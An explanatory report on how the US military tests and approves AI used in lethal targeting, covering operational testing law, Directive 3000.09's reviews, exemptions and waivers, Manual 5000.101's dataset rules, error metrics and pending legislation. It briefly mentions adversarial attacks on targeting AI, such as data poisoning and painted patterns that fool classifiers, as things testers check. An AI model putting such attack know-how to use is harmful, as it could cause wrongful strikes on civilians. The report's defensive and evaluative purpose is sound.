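# Staged Testing and Certification of AI in Lethal Targeting Decisions

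## How weapons are tested, and where AI enters the decision to attack

Armed forces test a new weapon in stages before they rely on it. Engineers check the parts in a laboratory and run simulations, then fly or fire prototypes on a range. Finally, ordinary soldiers or aircrew try to carry out a mission with the finished weapon. The later stages cost more and look more like combat. The stages are separated by decision points called gates, where officials examine set evidence before the weapon moves on. The same stages apply, at least in principle, to artificial intelligence that has a part in choosing what to attack. The AI may rank possible targets for an officer, recognise vehicles through a munition's camera, or control a weapon that picks and strikes a target with no further human action after launch.

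Most of the public record of such testing comes from the US Department of Defense (the current administration prefers "Department of War"), Congress, and the outside bodies that advise them.

### From requirement to full production

To acquire, for example, a small armed drone that can recognise vehicles, the military first writes a requirement stating what the drone must do, such as find and destroy tanks at night under radio jamming. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, a new Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced the older process for this step in January 2026. A programme manager then takes charge of cost, schedule and performance, and the manager's office writes a test and evaluation master plan. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of AI testing in the Air Force, describes the plan as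 containing decision points, criteria for judging results, and thresholds, which are the performance levels the drone must reach to pass.

Developmental test and evaluation (DT&E) comes first. The developer or government engineers working alongside it test components, then subsystems, then whole prototypes against the specification and the contract. For example, they check whether the camera can resolve a vehicle at the promised range and whether the recognition model reaches its promised score on stored images. If the drone fails, it goes back to the designers.

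Operational test and evaluation (OT&E) instead examines whether a military unit can do its job with the drone. Each service has an operational test agency that answers to the service chief, not to the people building the weapon. Its testers may assess designs and prototypes early, but their main work is the initial operational test. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) requires that test to use trained operators and drones built as the factory will build them, and to cover the whole mission under realistic combat conditions with enemy threats. The contractor's employees may take part only in jobs they would also do in a real deployment.

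Testers need production-standard drones before the factory reaches full production, so the law allows a small first batch, known as low-rate initial production. *Title 10* of the U.S. Code also intends the batch to establish a production base and to let output rise in an orderly way once operational testing has succeeded. The independent director's report informs the next decision, on full-rate production, which commits most of the money.

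This official is the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, which also refers to the office). The services run the tests and the director oversees them. For a major programme, the U.S. Code requires the director to approve the operational test plan and its funding in writing before testing starts, and to decide how many drones the test needs. Afterwards the director analyses the results and gives an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether it confirms that the items are "effective and suitable for combat". The director sends the same report to the Secretary of Defense and the defence committees of Congress. The department may not make its final decision to go beyond low-rate production until they have received it. Computer modelling or simulation alone does not count as the required operational test.

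The Department of Defense defines operational effectiveness as the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions in contested conditions. This measures the unit's performance with the system, so a drone with an excellent camera is ineffective if its crews cannot destroy tanks with it. Operational suitability is the degree to which the military can put the system into field use and keep it there, which includes reliability, maintenance, safety, training and the interface between person and machine. A drone that hits its targets but needs a specialist engineer at every launch might well be effective but unsuitable.

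The department must wait for the director's report before deciding on full production, but an official may still approve it if the report is unfavourable. The provision also does not stop the department from sending a system into operations before the production decision. In that case, it requires only that the director report as soon as practicable.

A limit on production numbers hardly restrains AI, because software costs almost nothing to copy. The department's instruction ties the initial operational test of a software programme to the decision to field it instead. Congress has since created an alternative test pathway for new capabilities in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, as the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* notes. The National Academies found that the Air Force had gone outside the normal acquisition process to add the tools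 of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to identify objects in imagery with software, to an intelligence network already in service.

### Why Congress created an independent director

Until the 1970s each service largely decided how to test its own weapons. The National Research Council's *Operational Testing and System Acquisition* (1998) recounts complaints from the late 1960s that test agencies were often subordinate to the organisations developing the weapons, that their staff turned over quickly, and that results hardly ever reached decision makers directly. In 1971 Congress required the Department of Defense to report operational test results to it, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense told the services to put testing under commands independent of the developers. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which opened that November.

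Programme managers have a conflict of interest. They win promotion by taking a programme to its next milestone or into full production, so they have reason to keep quiet about results that might delay or end it. Congress had recognised this incentive to conceal bad data by the early 1980s, and the National Research Council names it as a primary motive for creating the office. Managers who keep quiet are not necessarily dishonest, since they may sincerely believe that a fault is easy to fix and that legislators would overreact to it. The count of failures is also open to argument. In a "scoring conference", six to eight people, some of them representing the programme manager, go through possible test failures and decide which ones to count.

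Congress therefore gave the director some protection. Under the U.S. Code, the President appoints a civilian with the Senate's consent and must give Congress the reasons for any removal. The director may take views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval and is independent of the officials who buy weapons. The law also bars the director from any role in developmental testing except giving advice, so that the office does not judge work it has supervised.

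The new office was legally independent, but in 1987 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that it had in many cases copied its reports word for word from the services' own documents. DOT&E officials agreed and blamed a shortage of staff. By 1997 the auditors strongly endorsed the office's value. Staffing is in question again because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel while it oversees 272 programmes, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet*.

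### The steps of a strike, and three roles for AI

Militaries call the sequence of steps in an attack the kill chain. Accounts divide it differently, but five steps are enough to follow it. Suppose a brigade is looking for enemy armour.

- **Find:** a surveillance drone's camera picks up a warm shape under some trees.
- **Identify:** analysts work out whether the shape is a tank, whose it is, and whether it might be a decoy or a farm vehicle.
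- **Decide:** a commander judges whether an attack would be lawful and worthwhile, considers any civilians nearby, and chooses a weapon.
- **Engage:** a crew launches the munition, which flies to the target and detonates.
- **Assess:** someone looks at the result and reports whether the target is destroyed or needs another strike.

Errors at one step of this sequence carry over into later steps. If the analysts mistake a tractor for a tank, the commander can weigh everything else correctly and still order an attack on the wrong target.

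Targeting decision support software works on the early steps. It searches imagery and other intelligence, finds or ranks possible targets, and presents them to a person who decides. Tests have to include that person because people tend to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, which is called automation bias. An officer who approves every recommendation adds nothing to the software's reliability. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Department of Defense's rules for operational testing of AI, therefore has testers assess whether users can predict the system's actions and can recognise and react to unexpected ones.

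Recognition software aboard a munition is used later, mostly at the moment of engagement. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a small drone that circles and then dives on its target). An operator piloted it for most of the flight, and its guidance could keep pursuing the chosen target after the data link failed. The quadcopters that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, relied somewhat more on software. Operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight without a radio signal and use computer vision to identify and prioritise targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that US policy classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only the targets,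 or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The operator decides before the software last identifies the target, and nobody can correct an error while the link is down.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets by itself. People decide where, when and against what kind of target to activate it. Such weapons predate the current AI boom. From the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy could detect and attack radar transmitters without further instruction. A newer example is the Russian V2U of February 2025, which Ukrainian intelligence says can use AI to perceive, select and attack targets without an operator. In supervised autonomous weapons, an operator watches and can halt an attack.

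The same hardware can be used in more than one of these roles. According to Just Security, Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as able to carry out an entire mission under supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each attack. Test results from the version with an operator would not apply to the version without one, even if the recognition code were identical.

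### Image classifiers and language-model agents

Many recognition systems are image classifiers. A classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, usually with a score. Once the developers stop changing it, the same picture will normally produce the same label, so testers can gather pictures with known answers, run them through the classifier and count the mistakes.

The conditions a model operates in can change even when the model is frozen. Snow, new camouflage or a different camera can cause distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use. The National Academies consider it certain that deployed models will meet conditions missing from their training data. Developers respond by retraining the model, and the changed model needs testing again. The National Academies therefore concluded that the old sequence, in which developmental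 testing is finished before operational testing begins, fails for AI.

A language-model agent is much harder to test. It combines a model that generates text with software that turns the text into actions, such as a database query, a request for more imagery or a draft plan of attack. The result of each action becomes input for the next step. The company Scale AI uses the name "agentic warfare" for systems of this kind, which would plan and execute actions in several steps and propose courses of action to commanders. Testers have no complete set of right answers against which to check an agent's output. The agent may respond differently to the same request on different runs, and one coordinate misread early on can make every later step wrong. Testers can still measure narrow tasks, such as how often the agent correctly names the vehicle in a photograph, but a good score on one of these is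 little evidence that a twenty-step plan will be sound.

The official procedures fit the classifier much better. The Department of Defense's manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It leaves out reinforcement learning and generative AI, including language models, until test procedures for them mature. Demand for these models arose before the procedures were ready. By February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic were in open dispute over, among other things, the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

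### Counting the errors

Suppose testers show the imaginary drone's classifier 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are enemy tanks and 900 are civilian lorries and tractors. The counts below are invented.

| | Labelled a target | Labelled not a target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really a target | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Really not a target | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The 45 civilian vehicles that the classifier labelled as targets are false positives, and the 10 tanks it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of "target" labels that are correct, here 90 out of 135, or 67%. Recall is the share of real targets that the classifier detects, 90 out of 100, or 90%. The misidentification rate is the share of non-targets wrongly labelled as targets, 45 out of 900, or 5%. Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct, 945 out of 1,000, or 94.5%.

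Precision can fall sharply when the drone moves to an area where targets are rarer, even as accuracy rises. In a district with 10,000 vehicles, again including 100 tanks, a classifier that performs as well as before on each kind still catches 90 tanks, but it also mislabels 5% of the 9,900 civilian vehicles, producing 495 false positives. Only 90 of the 585 vehicles it labels as targets are tanks, a precision of about 15%. Accuracy rises slightly to 95%, though a classifier that never labelled anything a target would have an accuracy of 99%. An accuracy figure is close to useless unless one also knows how common targets were in the test and how common they will be in use.

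Developers can raise the score a classifier requires before it labels something a target, which reduces false positives but increases false negatives; lowering it does the reverse. The consequences of each error depend on the software's role. In decision support, a false positive goes to a person who may reject it, while in an autonomous weapon it can lead directly to an attack on civilians. A false negative may leave a tank free to fire on friendly troops.

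Developers are allowed to see the ordinary test dataset, and a model tuned against those images can score well on them but poorly on others. The Department of Defense therefore also calls for an independent test dataset, which testers withhold from the developer. It shares no items with the other datasets, has to represent operational conditions, and includes examples unlike those in the training data.

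### What certification means

Certification is an accountable authority's decision that a system is reliable enough for a stated use under stated conditions. The United States issues no single certificate of this kind for AI. The Department of Defense's general instruction on operational testing gives safety, airworthiness, interoperability and nuclear certification as examples, but does not include AI reliability. Under the instruction, the programme manager determines which certifications a system needs.

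The nearest equivalent is a chain of approvals by different people. If the imaginary drone is to attack on its own, Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires senior officials to review it before formal development and again before fielding. The service's test agency carries out the operational test. If the drone belongs to a major programme, the director approves the test plan beforehand and reports on the test afterwards. An acquisition official decides on full production, and a commander then decides whether to use the drone in a particular operation. Each person decides a different question, and the commander could see that every approval had been given and still not know how often the drone mistakes a tractor for a tank in the local terrain.

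Software that supports targeting decisions can face fewer reviews. The Congressional Research Service notes that the directive covers only weapon systems. On a plain reading, stand-alone software that only recommends targets therefore needs no senior review under the directive, even when officers order strikes based on its recommendations.

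## The written gates between the laboratory and the field

Two Department of Defense documents set most of the American gates. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires tests of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and adds two senior reviews for some weapons that choose their own targets. Those reviews do not apply to software that only recommends targets. Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers operational tests of AI-enabled systems in general, including both the recognition software in a munition and a program that ranks targets for an officer.

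The directive also leaves out cyber weapons, mines, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and all unarmed platforms. If an unarmed surveillance drone finds the tanks and an armed drone attacks them, only the armed drone is subject to the directive, even though a mistake by the surveillance drone can send the armed one to the wrong place.

### What a weapon's tests have to show

The directive's testing requirements apply whichever route a programme takes through the acquisition system, so a small drone the army buys in a hurry must meet them too. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. They must also show that it will keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. A drone sent to hunt tanks in one valley for twenty minutes may not move on to the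 next valley because it found none in the first. If it cannot stay within its limits, it must break off the attack or request input from an operator.

The weapon must also be robust enough to "minimize" the probability and consequences of failure. The Department of Defense defines this as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission, which is a looser standard than the word suggests. The definition expressly excludes reaching the lowest possible risk by never firing. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including civilian harm beyond what the law of war and the commander's intent allow. The directive gives no numerical value for "acceptable", but it makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum thresholds.

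Some requirements are specific to AI. Developmental and operational tests must check that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", so the check is only as demanding as the requirements the programme wrote. Testers must look for emergent behaviour, which nobody programmed and which arises from how the parts interact. They must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon with new data, since some faults will show up only after it enters service.

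When the software changes after the initial operational test, testers check that the change has not degraded critical safety features and look for new operating states, which are conditions the weapon can be in, such as searching, tracking or diving. DOT&E can order separate tests for each new state, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require another operational test of the whole system.

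This scheme suits conventional software, whose states engineers can list, better than it suits a retrained classifier. New training images can change which vehicles the drone classifies as tanks without changing the list of states. The general duty to test changes still applies, but testers cannot tell from the list how much testing the retrained drone needs.

### The two senior reviews

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon that does not qualify for an exemption before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. For a major programme, formal development starts at Milestone B, the decision to begin full engineering work. For other programmes, it starts after the preliminary design review. Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use. The Department of Defense counts putting a prototype into operations as fielding, but not tests, exercises or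 experiments.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls and the training allow it |
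| Time and area of attack | The design keeps attacks within the commander's intent | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the planned way of using the weapon take account of it | No separate item |
| Tests | Plans exist | Tests assess performance under realistic conditions |
| Correcting faults | No separate item | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough |
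| Monitoring | No separate item | Arrangements exist to notice changes in the environment, the data and the use |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

The early review covers a design and a set of plans, while the later one is supposed to cover evidence. But the directive's wording on testing before fielding is weak. The officials must verify that the tests "assess" the weapon's performance and reliability, to a standard that fits the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, but the directive does not specify what result the tests must produce. A test showing that the imaginary drone mislabels 5% of civilian vehicles would count as an assessment, as would one showing 0.5%, and the three officials have to decide whether either figure is good enough.

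DOT&E does not sign either approval. For weapons under its oversight, the office evaluates whether the tests were rigorous enough to give sufficient confidence. It also sits on the working group that supports the reviewers, alongside lawyers, the acquisition and research offices, and the Joint Staff. The directive does not require the three officials to follow the office's view.

An approval covers the weapon as the officials reviewed it. The service must seek a new one if the algorithms, mission, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the original approval no longer covers the weapon. A drone approved for attacking tanks in open desert would probably need another review before attacking self-propelled guns in farmland. It is much less clear whether a drone with the same job but a retrained recognition model would need one, because the Department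 of Defense does not define how different an algorithm must be. The working group advises on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service or agency asks.

### Which weapons are exempt

The directive exempts four groups of weapons from the senior reviews, though not from testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to work autonomously;
- autonomous weapons that an operator supervises and that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them, by striking incoming objects (not people) during sudden or massed attacks;
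- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way, again only against objects;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, such as jammers.

The defensive exemptions cover situations in which a person may react too slowly. A ship under attack from thirty missiles cannot wait for an officer to approve each shot. Its weapon also targets missiles in flight, so there are fewer civilians it could mistake for targets than there are for a drone over a village.

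The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is far broader, and it depends on intention. Under the Department of Defense's definition, a weapon qualifies if its users intend it to engage only the targets or target groups an operator has selected. Its software may still find and rank the targets, decide when to fire, and guide the weapon in its final approach. Just Security points out that some weapons that could now operate with full autonomy count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A drone of this kind can enter service without senior review, even though changing a software setting may be enough to allow autonomous use. The directive's safeguard is to bar regional and functional commanders from using or modifying such weapons outside the exemption without specific approval.

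The classification of some homing missiles can also depend on the procedures their crews follow. A missile that looks for its target only after launch is semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that maximise the chance that only the selected target is in view when the seeker switches on. The same missile, fired into a crowded area without those procedures, would be hard to classify as semi-autonomous. Testing the seeker alone therefore cannot show whether the missile is semi-autonomous.

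How loosely an operator may describe a "specific target group" is also open to dispute. The directive's glossary allows a particular formation of enemy tanks but excludes general classes of targets, and even a particular model of tank. This rules out "any armored vehicle," which Just Security treats as an unclear case, but it doesn't resolve Just Security's harder example. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, and by the time the drones arrive the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that may or may not have belonged to the formation, it is doubtful that the operator has selected those targets, and the swarm's exemption from senior review depends on whether the operator has.

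### Waivers, and how often officials have used the review

In cases of "urgent military need", any one of the four officials who sign the two reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them. The Department of Defense directive does not define the term or set an expiry date for waivers. An official who favours a weapon could therefore ask to waive the review in which a colleague might have objected to it.

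The waiver clause covers the senior approvals and the list of things the reviewers must verify. It does not mention the testing section or the services' separate duty to carry out a legal review. The imaginary drone would therefore still be formally required to undergo all its tests after a waiver, but nobody at the top of the department would have to confirm, before it was used in war, that the tests had happened or what the results were.

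Congress requires the department to notify it within 30 days of granting a waiver. The notice lets legislators ask questions but gives them no power to block the weapon, and a drone could fly many missions before the notice arrives. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 also requires the department to send the defence committees a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

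There appears to be no public count of reviews, approvals, refusals or waivers. Just Security infers from the directive that the United States does not currently authorise any offensive weapon with full autonomy, and knows of no report to the contrary, but it also notes that the department has never directly denied deploying one. The inference is not strong, because the directive sets out a process for approving such weapons rather than prohibiting them, and the existence of that process is no evidence of how many weapons have gone through it. If officials have seldom used the review, the reason could be that few weapons needed it, or that the services designed and labelled their weapons to stay within the exemptions. The public record does not show which, though the answer matters greatly for how much protection the review provides.

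### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

In a 5 June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, and the January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. The department may have drafted or issued an update without announcing it, and the memorandum also calls for a classified annex.

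The order calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but gives little indication of what should change. It leaves the reviews, exemptions and waiver clause to the Secretary of Defense, who could make the review either faster or stricter and still comply with the order.

*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from the Washington news outlet NOTUS, reports that legislators disagreed about the danger. The Democratic senator Ruben Gallego worried that the department would move too fast to consider the consequences, and had written to Defense Secretary Hegseth to ask what was going into the update. The Republican senator Mike Rounds was more concerned that any policy would be out of date within six months. Michael Horowitz, the former official responsible for the 2023 revision, said its drafters had made it adaptable to new technology. He was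 fairly relaxed about another revision and trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but thought Congress should pass a law setting out the human role in decisions to use force.

A department official also told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator has always been "in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities, but the published text does not support this. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and allows officials to approve weapons that select targets by themselves. A commander may satisfy the requirement by making a sound decision about where and when to launch. Just Security reports that the phrase has no formal definition, and that in 2016 American diplomats described it as deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on the setting. Because nobody has specified that level, testers cannot score a weapon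 against it, though they can measure whether an operator managed to stop an attack in time.

### Four datasets

The directive tells programmes that they must test their AI thoroughly. Manual 5000.101 goes into how. Its most concrete rules are about data, and the Department of Defense distinguishes four kinds:

| Dataset | What it is for | Does the developer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model; testers may not use it to judge operational performance | Yes |
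| Validation | Checking how well the model is learning and adjusting its settings; comes from the same population as the training data | Yes |
| Test | Assessing the trained model; may also come from that population | Yes |
| Independent test | Judging operational performance on unseen data that represent real conditions | No |

Suppose the developer of the imaginary drone films tanks and lorries on one American range during one summer and randomly divides the pictures into training, validation and test sets. The model may score 95% on the test set, and that score would accurately measure how well it recognises those vehicles on that range in summer. But it would reveal very little about how well the model recognises the same tanks under nets in a Baltic winter, which the independent test dataset is meant to measure.

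The independent set must share no items with the other three, draw on existing military planning scenarios, and allow for spurious or faulty inputs. It should also grow as testers learn more about the conditions the system will meet.

A test dataset can comply with the ban on shared items and still be too similar to the training data to provide a meaningful test. Two camera frames taken a tenth of a second apart are different items, but a model trained on one will do well on the other. Testers can catch this only if they know what data the developer used for training. The manual therefore gives them access to the training data, its history and the model's technical specifications, and tells them to help the programme manager write that access into the contract. Without those terms, a company could treat its data as a trade secret, and the testers could not check how independent their dataset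 was. The programme manager and the testers also appoint a "trusted agent" to help maintain the test data.

Reusing the independent test set also weakens it. If testers report which pictures the model got wrong, the developer can train on similar ones, and after a few rounds the set is no longer independent. The Department of Defense also allows synthetic images in both the training and the independent data, and only asks testers to identify which data are synthetic. If both sets come from the same simulator, a model can do well by learning how the simulator draws tanks.

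The manual also calls for testers to define what would make a test adequate. Its suggestions include measuring how far the test data differ from the training data, and checking whether combinations of conditions found in the field also occur in the data. A dataset can contain many snow scenes and many night scenes but none of snow at night. Five kinds of weather, three times of day, four kinds of terrain and six camouflage patterns give 360 combinations, even without varying the vehicle or the camera angle.

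### The model alone and the whole system

Even good data can test only the model, not the complete system. Under the manual, operational testing "may include" tests of the model by itself, but it "must include" tests of the model inside the complete system.

Tests of the model alone are cheap and can cover thousands of cases. Testers run pictures through it and calculate accuracy, precision and recall. They can also alter the pictures as an enemy might, to see whether a painted pattern makes the model miss a tank. The Department of Defense warns that training is partly random, so the same data can produce different models on different runs. A test result therefore applies only to the model tested, and a later model trained the same way on the same data needs its own test.

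A system can fail even when its model passes testing. Engineers often have to compress a model to fit the small computer on a drone. Compression can change the model's output, so the manual tells testers to consider the effects of compression and conversion. A system may also contain several models in a row. If one model finds 90% of the vehicles in a scene, and another correctly recognises 90% of the tanks among those the first has found, the pair will recognise only 81% of the tanks. The manual therefore tells testers to consider the combined outcome as well as each model.

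The system also includes people. Testers measure how quickly the system responds, how much work it can handle, how often it behaves in unintended ways, and how well users can interpret its decisions. They also examine the consequences of errors. For targeting decision support, this matters at least as much as the model's score.

For conditions too rare or too dangerous to stage on a range, the manual encourages combining real equipment, people in simulators and computer-generated forces, with separate checks that the simulation accurately represents the system and its surroundings. It also requires tests against attacks on the AI, such as data poisoning, in which an enemy tampers with the data used to build or test the model.

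Under the manual, testing continues after a system enters service. The programme's test plan must include monitoring for changes that call for new tests, and testers help arrange a way to return to an earlier version if the system starts to behave incorrectly. This suits retrained models better than the directive's list of operating states, because it has testers watch the data the model receives. Each programme still chooses the criteria that trigger a new test. For systems on DOT&E's oversight list, the director can approve exceptions to the manual's procedures.

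A separate Pentagon guidebook from September 2025 offers further advice on testing autonomous systems. Programmes can depart from it without anyone's permission, so it does not add a gate.

### The AI that the manual leaves out

The system of datasets and integration tests has a large gap. As issued in December 2024, the manual covers neither generative AI nor reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Yet the Department of Defense lists hallucinations, meaning generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, among the problems that a test plan must take into account. The department evidently knew about this failure of generative models but had no agreed procedure for testing the models themselves.

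Some testing requirements still apply to the excluded systems. A weapon trained to manoeuvre by reinforcement learning would still come under the directive's testing section, and the law would still require an operational test for a major programme. But the weapon's testers would have no official procedure designed for that kind of AI. A language model that suggests targets is covered even less, since neither the directive's senior reviews nor the manual's AI rules apply to it.

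This gap matters because the military already uses these models. NOTUS reported in June 2026 that systems such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT can help troops identify likely targets in conflicts like the war in Iran. The White House memorandum of 5 June orders standard test methods for national-security AI by early October but does not require officials to publish them.

### What Congress has proposed

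Most of these gates are department policy, which the department can rewrite or waive. Members of Congress tried to turn some of them into law through the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted provisions that largely follow a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee's Republican majority accepted them into the main text in June. The Democratic senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly had each made separate proposals on military AI, and the committee also adopted substantial parts of Kelly's.

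The Senate text would write the directive's review into law. It would also sort systems into two levels of risk and make approvals expire after three years, whereas approvals under the 2023 directive do not expire. Programmes would have to retest systems after changes. DOT&E would have to ensure that systems work as expected in realistic conditions against adaptive enemies. The directive already contains similar language, but the Senate text would give it the force of law.

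The text also creates a repository of incidents, covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This may be the most useful addition for testers. If a drone locks on to an ambulance and then loses it behind a building, nobody is harmed, so the event might otherwise go unrecorded outside the unit. The next independent test dataset should still include such cases.

Accounts of the Senate text differ on whether it clarifies the human role. NOTUS judged that it does not detail what appropriate human judgement would look like. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require that operators be able to supervise the system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system record the data and logic by which it selected targets. Both accounts are accurate. Testers could check all of these requirements, but none of them establishes how long an officer should spend on a recommendation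 or how much the officer must know before approving it.

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft of May 2026, directs the department to update its policies, including the 2023 directive. The updated policies would have to cover autonomous weapons and AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about the use of force, and set requirements for approval, testing, human involvement, audits and quick revalidation after changes. The draft would thus bring recommendation software under a policy with an approval requirement, which the 2023 directive does not do. But it lets the department decide how strict the requirements should be, while the Senate text puts more of them into the statute. The draft also sets up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

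None of these provisions appears to have become law by October 2026. The House passed its bill on 22 July, according to *US HB8800* (2026) on LegiScan, a site that tracks legislation. Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) reports that the vote was mainly along party lines and that the Senate's version had stalled. The latest Senate action in LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) is a motion of 27 July to take up the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, was still writing to the leaders of both armed services committees about the defence bill on 6 October, in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Congress often completes the yearly defence act in December, and negotiators may drop or rewrite a provision that only one chamber wants.

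### The British policy

JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's November 2024 policy on dependable AI, covers AI throughout British defence, rather than dividing the subject between a weapons policy and an AI testing manual. Software that recommends targets therefore comes under the same policy as a weapon that attacks them. The ministry's main branches appoint senior officers to answer for responsible use of AI, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level. The House draft would move the American rules some way in this direction by requiring approval for systems that influence the use of force, even if they carry no weapon.

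## Who decides how reliable is reliable enough

American policy ties the standard of testing to the harm an error could do. Before an autonomous weapon enters formal development, senior reviewers must verify that its test plans will establish its reliability to a "sufficient standard", given the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. A jammer that might disrupt the wrong radio can therefore pass with less evidence than a drone that might fire at the wrong vehicle, but the policy gives no error rate for either.

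No single reliability figure would suit both a ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles and a drone that hunts tanks among farms, which is a good reason to keep a number out of a general policy. Somebody then has to set a figure for each weapon, and the Department of Defense directive is vague about who. It mentions "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" only once, among research priorities that the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees, and does not make them a condition of approval. The same official oversees the writing of "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that are not AI. For the AI, the matching duty is to help write testable requirements for the department's ethical principles, one of which is that AI should be reliable. No such thresholds appear to be public.

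### The people who fill the gap

The service that wants the weapon usually sets the first number. Suppose the army requires the imaginary drone to recognise 90% of tanks at two kilometres. This sets a minimum recall but doesn't limit misidentifications. A contractor can meet the requirement by lowering the score at which the classifier labels something a tank, but the drone will then mislabel more tractors as tanks. Testers who check the AI against its design requirements will still pass it.

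The programme manager turns the requirement into contract terms and test thresholds, and can add the limit on misidentification that the requirement lacks. A manager who is short of time has a reason to leave that limit out, because the system could fail any threshold that is added.

Military Standard 882E, the department's method for system safety, is the nearest thing to a general scale of acceptable risk. The directive requires the services to apply it. Engineers grade each hazard by severity and probability, and the worse the combination, the more senior the official who must accept the remaining risk. The standard treats software differently because engineers can rarely estimate from past data how often a software function will fail. They grade it by how much control it has, and functions with more control require more rigorous design and testing. The official who accepts the risk of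 a recognition model may therefore learn how carefully it was built and tested, but not how likely it is to mistake a tractor for a target.

Operational testers can supply that figure, at least for the conditions they tested. They might report that the drone mislabels 5% of civilian vehicles and that a unit hunting tanks with it is effective. By calling the unit effective, they in a sense accept the 5%, although nobody asked them to set the limit. Senior reviewers then decide whether the result is good enough.

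The commander takes on whatever risk remains. Under the directive, commanders must use a weapon with appropriate care and in line with its testing and certification. The law of war also requires them to verify each target as far as feasible, and to call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The commander knows more than any of the others about the place of the attack, but probably less about the model. The misidentification rate in an orchard may be very different from the rate testers measured in desert.

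### Legal review of new weapons

Lawyers can stop a weapon that everyone else has accepted. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty applies from a weapon's study and development through its adoption. The United States has not ratified the protocol and reviews weapons under its own policy. A Defense Department directive requires a legal review when a service intends to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

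The lawyers ask, among other things, whether users can direct the weapon at a military target and limit its effects as the law requires. A weapon that by its nature strikes soldiers and civilians without distinction is unlawful, however careful its user. For the imaginary drone, the lawyers need to know how often it mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks in the places where the army expects to use it. They should ask for that figure before the tests, because a trial that measures only recall won't provide it. A group of American, Chinese, Indian and European experts similarly recommended that states design test requirements so that reviewers can judge whether a system complies with the law. Their paper is summarised in *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

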